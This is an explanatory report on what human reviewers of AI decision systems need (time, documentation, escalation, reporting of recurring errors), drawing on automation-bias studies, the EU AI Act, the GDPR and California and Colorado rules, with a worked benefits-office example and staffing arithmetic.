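# Supporting Human Reviewers of AI: Time, Documentation, Escalation and the Reporting of Recurring Errors

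## What a human reviewer of AI does and why support matters

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence to recommend decisions or carry out tasks assign a person, the reviewer, to check the results and step in when something is wrong. Laws and research papers also use the terms "overseer" and "operator". Reviewers work in benefits offices, hospitals, insurers and hiring departments, and at companies whose AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Some laws require them, including the EU's AI Act for uses it classes as high-risk. Whether a reviewer catches errors depends heavily on what the employer provides: enough time, documents that explain the system, someone to turn to with a hard case, and a way to report recurring errors.

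A reviewer's work usually involves two organisations. The provider develops and supplies the AI system. The deployer uses the system in its own work and employs the reviewers.

### One case, from recommendation to decision

In a hypothetical example, a benefits office pays people whose income averages less than €1,400 a month. A claimant earns €300 a week, which averages €1,300 a month, so the claimant qualifies. But the claim arrives in a month with five paydays. The AI system adds up the five payments, compares the €1,500 total with the limit and recommends refusal.

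The recommendation reaches a reviewer with the sum, the limit and a one-line reason. If the reviewer opens the payslips, notices five of them a week apart and works out the average, they will override the system, which means rejecting or changing what it recommended. If they read only the summary, they will see that €1,500 is over the €1,400 limit and let the refusal stand, and the file will record a human decision just as it would for an override.

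The first outcome takes a few minutes more than the second. It is also much more likely if the reviewer already knows that the system adds up pay by calendar month. That weakness belongs in the instructions for use, the document in which a provider tells deployers what a system is for, how well it works and where it fails. A reviewer who is unsure how the rule treats a fifth payday needs escalation, which means passing the case to someone with more authority, knowledge or time. A reviewer who has seen this error three times in a week also needs a way to raise a pattern flag, a report that the system keeps making the same kind of error, because correcting one claim does not report the pattern.

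The office's AI system recommends 1,000 outcomes a day. Staff review the 400 refusals and let the 600 approvals through. Twenty of the refusals are wrong, and 12 of those come from the payday fault, which affects people paid weekly. They receive 40 of the 400 refusals, so 30% of their refusals are wrong. The other eight errors have unrelated causes and make up about 2% of the remaining 360 refusals. A reviewer who checks a tenth of the refusals sees one or two payday errors a day among 40 cases, and has little reason to connect them.

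### Kinds of reviewer

The most familiar human reviewer of AI is the caseworker in a benefits office. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review. The department said staff would make all the decisions, but they would be deciding on claims the model had selected.

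Claims assessors do similar work on insurance, pension or disability claims. Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs have said that AI will not replace human claims processors. But Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reported that the Illinois congresswoman Nikki Budzinski said some employees were finding that the claims tools produce incorrect information, the kind of complaint from which pattern flags are built.

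Clinicians bring more expertise and authority to reviewing AI than hiring managers do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist whose AI tool marks suspect regions on a head scan and gives a probability of bleeding. The radiologist can change the report before anyone acts on it. The paper also describes a hiring manager whose AI system scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. The manager may ignore the score but also has to fill the post quickly. The same person both uses the system and checks it, and those two roles can conflict.

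Content moderators judge posts that an automated system has marked as harmful, often with only seconds for each. Many work for subcontractors and look at graphic violence and child abuse material, often without counselling. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses these moderators in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

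Supervisors of AI agents check actions more than recommendations. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, for instance by writing and running code. Its supervisor approves, corrects or stops what it does. A long run of harmless requests causes approval fatigue, a decline in the supervisor's attention. Gaube and colleagues warn that when many agents interact, checking them in real time may not be feasible, and the system may need limits set before it starts.

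### Four conditions for effective review

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight exists to reduce risk, and that a person can reliably reduce a risk only if four conditions hold.

The first is causal power, which means the reviewer can change something that matters. A broken stop button does not provide it, and neither does an override that the organisation ignores by default. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognise the risk and the action that would avert it. This does not require perfect knowledge. The third is self-control, the ability to choose an action and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep removes it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to the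 people affected. In the paper's example, a racist who oversees university admissions overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. That reviewer may have full power, knowledge and self-control, but lacks fitting intentions.

On this account, the first three conditions together make a reviewer morally responsible. A reviewer who had no time to understand a case, or no authority to change it, is therefore not morally responsible for the error, even if they signed the file. The EDPS adopts the four conditions but replaces self-control with agency, the ability to override the system when appropriate. It also observes that reviewers may hold back from overriding the system because they fear what will happen if it later proves right.

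The definition is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues leave words like "sufficient" open on purpose, because a factory robot and an admissions tool demand different things of the person watching. It cannot tell the benefits office how many minutes a refusal needs. It is more useful for finding out what is missing, since all four conditions have to hold at once. Time, documentation, escalation and pattern flags each serve some of them:

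| Support | Conditions it mainly serves | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Epistemic access, self-control | The reviewer can open the payslips, and is not too exhausted to read them |
| Documentation | Epistemic access | The reviewer knows that the system adds up pay by calendar month |
| Escalation | Causal power, epistemic access | Someone with the authority or the knowledge to settle the fifth-payday question takes the case |
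| Pattern flags | Causal power, fitting intentions | The reviewer can affect the system as well as the claim, and has a reason to keep looking |

Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as a threat to epistemic access, and also to causal power when the reviewer has only a split second to override. Exhaustion weakens every condition except causal power. Their list of factors does not include escalation or the flagging of recurring errors, but one of their examples is similar. They suggest that for an admissions tool, it might be enough if the reviewer can disregard an output and then forward possible issues to the provider.

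The link between pattern flags and intentions is more tentative. It rests partly on *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), a study in which computer scientists and psychologists were asked to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards, participants said they needed a clear role, insight into how the AI decides, exchange with colleagues and a chance to contribute something meaningful. These were four small workshops about grading, so they are evidence of what reviewers say they want, but not of whether providing it reduces errors.

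Several conditions failed together in Poland's public employment service. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but the EDPS recounts that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. More time alone would not have helped the advisers in those offices, because they lacked causal power despite their formal authority.

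The four supports also do not guarantee that reviewers have fitting intentions. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported, staff were formally responsible for validating debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because management set targets for the number of notices and not for their accuracy. The EDPS also cites experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A benefits office that measures its reviewers by the number of cases they close should expect similar behaviour.

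### Why checking a machine is hard

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and not look for evidence against it. In a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, reported in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), 27 radiologists read 40 cases, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong; very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These gaps combine the help of good advice with the harm of bad advice, so they overstate the harm alone, but very experienced readers were clearly still affected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026),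 pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, while good advice led them to correct a wrong judgement in 29 others. That 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it does not contradict the radiologists' much larger drop. People also err in the opposite direction. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared West Point with the general public, found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Reviewers can therefore do harm by overriding the AI too often, and a high override rate does not prove that the review is good.

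Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this difficulty long before modern AI, in industrial plants and flight decks where automation had taken over the routine work and left a person to watch for failures. Vigilance studies had shown that when little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot watch it effectively for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that the organisation installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, then asked the operator to check that it decides well. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Skills also fade without use, including those of the supervisor whom the operator is supposed to call. Her argument applies only partly to the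 benefits office. A reviewer there handles separate cases and can check income against payslips without having to decide better or faster than the computer. The task is therefore possible, provided the reviewer has time to open the payslips and has not gone two years without working out a claim by hand.

### Why correcting cases does not correct the system

Suppose the benefits office gets all this right and its reviewers catch all 12 payday errors, so the claimants get their money. The next day, the system makes the same mistake about 12 more people. After twenty working days, the reviewers have made 240 corrections without fixing the cause. If they catch only three errors in four, which would be a respectable rate, 60 people will have lost a benefit they were entitled to.

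Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight means dealing with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects the report on one patient. Systemic oversight means reviewing many outputs together and changing the AI system, the task or the organisation around it. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual obligations, and can include requiring changes from the people who run the system. One person may hold more than one of these roles.

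Their hiring example has the same structure as the payday fault. Poor sound causes errors in the transcripts of recorded interviews. The errors are worse for applicants whose first language is not English, and these applicants' scores drop. The hiring manager can ignore one such applicant's score. A technician who compares scores across groups can see the shift and stop the scoring. A compliance officer judges whether the shift is unfair treatment and can also stop the system. Each of them depends on reports from the others. When the authors wrote this arrangement down, they noticed another risk, that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

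In the benefits office, the reviewers are the real-time layer. Repairing the income calculation is systemic work for the deployer's analysts or the provider's engineers. A pattern flag connects the two. Without one, the analysts see at most a 5% error rate across all refusals. The fault also causes wrong approvals. Someone who earns €330 a week averages €1,430 a month and does not qualify, but in a month with four paydays the system counts €1,320 and recommends approval. Nobody reviews approvals, so reviewers will not find that error however carefully they check refusals.

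Frequent correction is a warning sign. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises that a system needing frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm should not go into production until someone has dealt with the underlying risks. Twelve overrides among the 40 people paid weekly are a reason to stop using the system for that group until its income calculation works, even though twelve among all 400 refusals may look like reviewers doing their job.

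## What the law requires organisations to give reviewers

The law either requires organisations to support their reviewers or rewards them for doing so. The EU's AI Act requires it for the uses it classes as high-risk. Other laws put extra duties on automated decisions but lift them where a person really made the decision, so an organisation benefits from being able to show that its reviewers could have disagreed with the system. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), California's rules on automated decisions and a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 all rely heavily on this incentive. Only Colorado's rules explicitly mention the reviewer's time.

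### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets the reviewer understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output correctly. The reviewer must also be able to disregard or override the output in any particular case, and to stop the system safely. How much of this a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting.

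The Act treats systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for benefits, so it would cover the benefits office's system with the payday fault. Reviewers there can override the recommendation, but nothing on the screen helps them see that €1,500 is five weeks' pay. A provider would find it hard to argue that this display meets Article 14, and adding the payment dates would be an easy fix.

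The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers for one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

The text in the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence and training correspond roughly to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and authority to causal power. "Support" is the broadest of the four terms, and the Act does not define it. It could plausibly include enough time per case, a specialist to consult, or counselling for a content moderator, but a deployer could also read it as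 only a manual and a telephone number.

The next paragraph of the article adds to the uncertainty by preserving the deployer's freedom "to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. Deployers therefore choose how many reviewers to employ and how many cases each one gets. But this freedom covers only how they carry out the measures, and they must also follow the system's instructions for use. Suppose the provider of the benefits system wrote that a reviewer must open the payslips before confirming any refusal. An office that allowed 20 seconds a file could not credibly claim to be following the instructions. If the provider wrote only that "a human should review the output", the same office would be unlikely to breach that instruction.

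The time the Act secures for a reviewer may therefore depend on the instructions the provider writes, and a provider that sells its system as a way to save labour has little reason to ask for more labour. The duty to give "necessary support" applies whatever the instructions contain, but such a general duty is much harder to enforce than a specified step.

Companies that breach Article 26 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Each member state decides whether its public bodies, such as benefits offices, can be fined.

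None of these duties binds deployers yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including benefits, hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

This was largely because the harmonised standards were late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these technical standards, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The two bodies missed their original 2025 deadline. Their work includes a draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, which should eventually make Article 14 more concrete. It will not clarify "necessary support", because the harmonised standards cover the requirements for systems and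 not how a deployer organises its work.

An answer is more likely to come from guidelines. The European Commission announced in November 2025 that it would write some on the obligations of deployers, but it then missed its February 2026 deadline for other guidelines, on which systems count as high-risk. Hiring and training take months, so a deployer planning for December 2027 would be unwise to wait for the guidelines on deployers before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

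### The GDPR and the UK's version of it

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers many of the same decisions. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent or a law that authorises them, and must normally let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result. The article does not apply if a human genuinely takes part in the decision, which gives organisations a strong motive to say that one did.

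Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, oversight is genuine only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum review time, but considering all the data takes time. A reviewer in the benefits office who reads the €1,500 summary and never opens the payslips has not done so. The office would probably be making solely automated decisions about those claimants, even though an official signed each one.

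Courts have taken a similarly practical view. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score calculated by SCHUFA, a German company that passes such scores to lenders, itself counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had noted that a poor score led to refusal in almost every loan application. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court examined how Uber had shut drivers out of its app over suspected fraud. Uber argued that staff had checked these cases, but the court was not satisfied that their role had been much more than symbolic.

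The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR, and under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. According to AI guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. A manager can therefore turn reviewed decisions into solely automated ones just by raising the caseload.

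Employers seem to be poor judges of whether their human involvement is meaningful. When the ICO looked at automated recruitment tools, most employers said the tools only supported decisions, mainly because they believed that people were meaningfully involved. They generally required hiring managers to review the scores. But the ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that employers were, in practice, using the tools to make solely automated decisions. A written instruction to review scores is therefore weak evidence that anyone reviewed them, and an organisation that relies on one should expect a regulator to look at what its managers do.

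### California

California's regulations on automated decision-making also take effect on 1 January 2027. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares them with Colorado's and finds that California's threshold is much higher. Its regulations cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement.

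To meet the regulations' definition of human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it alongside any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The definition does not mention time, though as with the GDPR, it is hard to see how anyone could analyse "other relevant information" in a few seconds.

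The regulations do not apply to a business that passes this test. Otherwise, the business must give notice before using the system, explain on request how the system reached its output, and either let people opt out or offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. There are exceptions, including one for some tools that only assess ability to do a job or a course and do not discriminate unlawfully.

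Meeting the definition has very different consequences from failing it, which makes it attractive to a business that wants to be exempt. The definition is also easy to satisfy on paper, because a training certificate and a line in a job description appear to cover two of its three parts. The remaining part is whether the reviewer actually analysed the information, and the ICO found British employers mistaken on this point.

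The regulations do not cover every reviewer described so far. They apply to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and they exclude public benefits and insurance. Colorado's law covers both, has no such size threshold, and also applies to nonprofit organisations.

### Colorado's presumption that the score mattered

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. Its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, became law on 14 May 2026. It covers systems whose output materially influences a consequential decision about a person, such as one about a job, a loan or a benefit. To count as a material influence, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November, but they were not yet final in early December. Drafts from August and October are still in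 circulation with different numbering and wording, so a compliance plan based on either needs checking against the November text.

The rules assign the burden of proof. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruitment newsletter, quotes the adopted wording of Rule 6.2. The state presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the output ranks, scores, classifies or makes a recommendation about a person and the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision. If a recruiter has seen a candidate's match score, the state therefore presumes that the score influenced the recruiter, regardless of what the recruiter remembers.

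The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. According to Staney, the evidence the rules list includes that this person:

- carried out "an independent review or analysis of substantial information" other than the output
- "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so
- had the authority to conduct their own review
- had the subject-matter expertise to do it.

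Evidence that the decision went against the output also counts.

In an example in Rule 6.3, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding. The employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list and looks at nothing else, the employer has no rebuttal. Staney also quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips, which warns that saying a human made the final call "is not, by itself, a rebuttal".

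"Reasonably necessary" ties the time reviewers get to the work they have to do, without setting a number of minutes. A benefits office would have to show that its reviewers had long enough to examine the payslips in a refusal, and a staffing plan that assumes 30 seconds a case would count against it. The office would also need records from the time of the decision, which few employers keep. Staney, after 20 years in recruitment, cannot recall anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had decided on a candidate, although employers always tracked how fast they did it.

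The presumption only determines whether the law covers the decision, so it does not create a right to adequate time. Giving recruiters ten seconds per candidate does not break the rule, but the employer loses the chance to rebut the presumption and then owes candidates the notices, explanations and reviews that the law requires for covered systems. Some employers may find meeting these duties cheaper than slower recruiting.

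### Review at the request of the person affected

One of the duties that follow is to give a person who has received an adverse decision a further human review on request, separate from any checking done before the decision. Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes the statutory minimum as a trained individual with the authority to override the decision. The adopted rules go further, and by Staney's account AI "may not assist" in the review at all, which rules out using a second model to check the first.

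Workforce Bulletin's *Inside Colorado’s Senate Bill 26-189* notes that people can ask for meaningful human review only "when reasonable". The rules also specify when a company may decline, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), so the value of the right will depend on how often companies do so.

Staney gives the deadlines:

| Event | What the deployer must do | Time allowed |
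|---|---|---|
| An adverse decision | Explain the decision and the part the system played in it | 30 days |
| A request for more information | Answer it | 15 days |
| A request for human review | Confirm the request | 10 days |
| A request for human review | Complete the review | 45 days |

These deadlines protect the person who is waiting but do little for the reviewer. An office could let a request sit for 44 days, review it for two minutes on the last day and still be on time. Deadlines can even make matters worse if requests pile up and managers speed up reviews in response. The requirement that the review be meaningful should prevent this, but it is harder to check than whether a deadline was met.

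Enforcement is uncertain for now. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must allow 60 days to correct a violation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 law, then joined the attorney general in asking a federal court to suspend enforcement. The National Law Review reports that the court agreed on 27 April 2026, and Staney describes enforcement as on hold until two weeks after the judge rules in the case. But the pause could be short. The order came 17 days before the new law, which dropped the duties on algorithmic discrimination at the centre of the dispute, and the National Law Review expects many of xAI's claims to fall away as a result. The pause also does not move the law's starting date, so a deployer that uses it to delay training its reviewers is taking a risk.

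### The dispute over Colorado's rules

Business groups objected to the timetable and to the presumption. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other groups complained in October about the short time to comply and possible conflicts with existing laws. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, or a grace period or staged dates, and criticised the state for not publishing a numerical estimate of compliance costs. Crenshaw named meaningful human review among the duties that should come first under staged dates.

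The CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that Colorado's threshold for the presumption was significantly lower than California's. In the October draft, the presumption applied when the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw argued that this would include cases where a trained reviewer independently reached the same answer as the machine, so the rule "penalizes accuracy" and weakens the incentive to have human review at all.

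Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove influence. In the benefits office, 380 of the day's 400 refusals are correct. A perfect reviewer would agree with all 380, but so would one who never opened a file. The outcomes alone don't show which kind of reviewer the office has, and only the deployer can collect evidence that does. That seems a good reason to put the burden of proof on the deployer, provided the proof takes little work to produce. A log of which documents the reviewer opened, and for how long, would be a start, but a written justification for each of the 380 correct refusals would take time away from finding the 20 wrong ones.

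Crenshaw also wanted the state to confirm that the law doesn't cover tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as threshold-based eligibility checks, because the tools themselves involve no discretion. The payday fault is a good argument against this exemption, since its calculation involves no discretion and still wrongly refuses 12 people a day.

Three consumer advocacy groups, by contrast, called for stronger rules in October: the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) and the children's group Fairplay. In comments filed in July, they had welcomed the attorney general's decision to write rules (EPIC, CFA and Fairplay, 2026). EPIC also sent a lawyer to testify at the public hearing. According to Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, proposed that deployers keep records, made at the time,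 of what the human decision-maker actually considered. Thornhill also proposed that reviewers have the authority to change the result.

The attorney general's October draft gave each side part of what it wanted. It did not give businesses a later start date, but the office said in a cover letter that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" and use discretion while companies came into compliance. Crenshaw replied, fairly, that such a statement does not bind anyone later. The draft also gave businesses more ways to rebut the presumption by recognising independent review and other evidence from the time of the decision, which Crenshaw called an improvement.

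Under the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the presumption depends on whether the deployer reviewed the output, and no longer on whether it agreed with the output. Going against the output is now one way to rebut the presumption. This answers the complaint about penalising accuracy without narrowing the presumption. Advocates of stronger rules kept the presumption and a right to human review that is more detailed than the statute's minimum. Thornhill's records are, in effect, what an employer now needs to rebut the presumption.

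### Which of the four supports the laws cover

None of the four laws covers all the support a reviewer needs. The table compares the AI Act's duties with the tests of human involvement in the GDPR guidelines, California's regulations and Colorado's rebuttal evidence. Its entry on documentation in Colorado draws on the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), which describes the statute's duty on developers (Colorado's word for providers).

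| Support | EU AI Act | GDPR | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Implied by "necessary support" | Implied by the need to consider all relevant data | Implied by the need to analyse relevant information | Named, as rebuttal evidence |
| Documentation | Named, as instructions for use | Implied by competence | Implied by the need to interpret the output | Named, as a duty of developers towards deployers |
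| Escalation | Implied at most, by "necessary support" | Not in the test | Not in the test | Not in the listed evidence |
| Pattern flags | Implied by the deployer's duty to monitor the system and inform the provider | Not in the test | Not in the test | Not in the listed evidence |

Because of the gap on escalation, an arrangement that seems sensible may not meet the legal tests. Suppose junior staff in the benefits office check all 400 refusals but may not change any, and pass the doubtful ones to a team leader. The team leader has the authority that the GDPR and California tests require, and may well open the payslips. But if the juniors pass on only 30 cases, nobody with authority has considered the other 370, and the office would struggle to show human involvement in them. Escalation works better, both legally and practically, when junior reviewers can also override the system themselves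 and pass cases on because they are hard.

The laws mostly omit pattern flags because their tests of human involvement apply to one decision at a time. The benefits office could give its reviewers ample time, keep excellent records and override all 12 payday refusals every day. Under Colorado's rules, it would then have strong evidence of human involvement in each of those claims, but producing that evidence would not require anyone to report the recurring error to the people who could fix the calculation.

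## How much time review takes and how to staff for it

None of these laws sets a number of minutes for a review, though Colorado's "time reasonably necessary" comes closest. In the UK, the ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit guidance, asks organisations to give reviewers "a manageable caseload" and enough resource to spend appropriate time on their tasks, but gives no figure either. Each organisation therefore has to work out the figure from its own cases. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to measure fairly how long a careful review takes, and to stop targets and tiredness from cutting reviews short once the organisation has paid for the time.

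### Timing a careful review

The organisation should first write down what a careful review includes. For a refusal in the benefits office, the reviewer opens the payslips, checks their dates, works out average monthly income, compares it with the limit, reads anything else on the file and records a reason. Experienced reviewers then do all this for a random sample of refusals while someone times them. A colleague repeats some of the reviews to check the results. The reviewers need to know that nobody will use the times to rate them, or they will hurry.

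The computer's logs record how long reviews take at the present caseload, so their average can't replace this step. In an understaffed office, the logged times would come from rushed reviews, and a manager who relied on them would wrongly conclude that the office had enough people.

The next step is to sort the cases by difficulty. The EDPS gives the example of a system that labels images. Confirming that a picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a driving offence. The benefits office might find three kinds of refusal:

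| Kind of refusal | Cases a day | Minutes each | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly pay, income clearly over the limit | 240 | 6 | 1,440 |
| Weekly or irregular pay, or income near the limit | 120 | 16 | 1,920 |
| Self-employment, several jobs or missing papers | 40 | 36 | 1,440 |
| All refusals | 400 | 12 on average | 4,800 |

The typical refusal takes six minutes to review, but the average is 12, because the hardest tenth of cases takes 30% of the time. A manager who timed a few ordinary files and planned for six minutes would hire about half the reviewers the office needs. The categories should depend on things staff can see before the review starts, such as how often the claimant gets paid, because otherwise the office can't use them to forecast work or share it out.

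When review times vary this much, the office needs a fairly large sample to estimate the average. With 60 refusals chosen at random, the margin of error would be about two and a half minutes either way, which could raise or lower the number of reviewers needed by three or four. Timing 20 cases of each kind would give a tighter estimate for the same number of reviews, because the office already knows how many of each kind it receives.

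### From minutes to reviewers

The number of reviewers follows from four quantities:

reviewers = (cases × minutes per case) ÷ (usable minutes per reviewer × planned share of time busy)

Usable minutes are what remains of the working day after breaks, meetings and training. An eight-hour day has 480 minutes, and 360 usable minutes is a reasonable figure for an office job. The planned share of time busy is the share of usable minutes that the office fills with cases. At 80%, each reviewer has 288 minutes a day for reviewing. The 400 refusals need 4,800 minutes, which divided by 288 gives 16.7, so the office needs 17 reviewers.

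The same formula gives the time per case for a team that already exists:

| Reviewers on duty | Minutes per case if they review all 400 | Cases they can review at 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.8 | 192 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 288 |
| 17 | 12.2 | 408 |

Eight reviewers have almost enough time to review a simple refusal, so they would seem to be coping on most files. But they have only about a third of the time they need to review a claim with weekly pay, and those are the claims the payday fault affects.

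Planning for reviewers to be busy 80% of the time leaves room for cases that arrive unevenly and sometimes take three times as long as others. For a single reviewer whose cases arrive at random and vary a lot in length, a standard result in queueing theory is that the average case waits *u*/(1 − *u*) times the length of an average review before anyone opens it, where *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With 12-minute reviews, that is 48 minutes at 80%, 108 minutes at 90% and nearly four hours at 95%. A team of 17 that shares one queue has much shorter waits, but they also climb steeply as the spare time disappears. In a benefits office, an hour's wait harms nobody, but reviewers who see the pile growing may cut their reviews short to keep up. Spare time also lets them ask a colleague about a hard case or write up a recurring error.

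The formula gives the number of people on duty, so the office has to employ more than that. If 15% of staff are away on a normal day, it needs 20 reviewers on the payroll.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies the same limit to whole institutions, where the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewer time available. If that load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays flat, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. The argument is theoretical, and Naito limits it to places where anyone can submit as much as they like, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI. A benefits office's caseload depends on its population and its rules, so hiring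 can keep pace.

### What people do when time runs short

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked 316 people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens using logical rules. Each person had 20 minutes, and some saw countdown timers. Most got advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some of these people saw the advice before they answered, and others saw it only after giving a first answer. Overreliance here means following the advice when it is wrong.

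| When the advice appeared | Overreliance, without and with timers | Accuracy, without and with timers | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the person answered | 41%, 59% | 77%, 74% | 76, 41 |
| After a first answer | 36%, 44% | 79%, 76% | 79, 55 |
| Never | does not apply | 66%, 51% | 86, 44 |

Among people who saw the advice first, the timers raised overreliance by 18 percentage points, but accuracy fell by only three. The advice was usually right, so people who followed it faster still did well on average. A manager who tracked only overall accuracy would have concluded that the faster pace did almost no harm. The benefits office could make this mistake even more easily, because only 5% of its refusals are wrong and a reviewer who confirms every one is right 95% of the time.

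In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 159 people worked in alternating blocks with and without timers. People who had completed a timed block stayed fast when they later worked without a timer. If reviewers behave the same way, an office that hires more staff may find that its existing reviewers still rush, and it would need to retrain them as well. This is a guess based on a 20-minute session with members of the public, but an office can easily check it by timing reviews again after the new staff arrive.

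Professionals seem to respond less strongly to time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, half of them against a ten-second countdown. Their reliance on the AI, measured from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With so few cases, neither the equal counts nor the larger errors are firm findings. The researchers also point out that time pressure in a hospital comes from the number of cases rather than a clock on the screen.

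Patent examiners provide evidence from real caseloads, although they were not checking an AI system. Wasserman, in *Responses to questions for the record*, told the US Senate that each promotion at the US patent office cuts the hours an examiner is given per application by about 10% to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual examiners through successive promotions. With less time, the examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. An examiner has to search for earlier inventions to reject an application, so a shortage of time favours granting it. Reviewers of AI are in a similar position, because confirming a recommendation usually takes less work than overriding it.

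### When extra time helps, and when it does not

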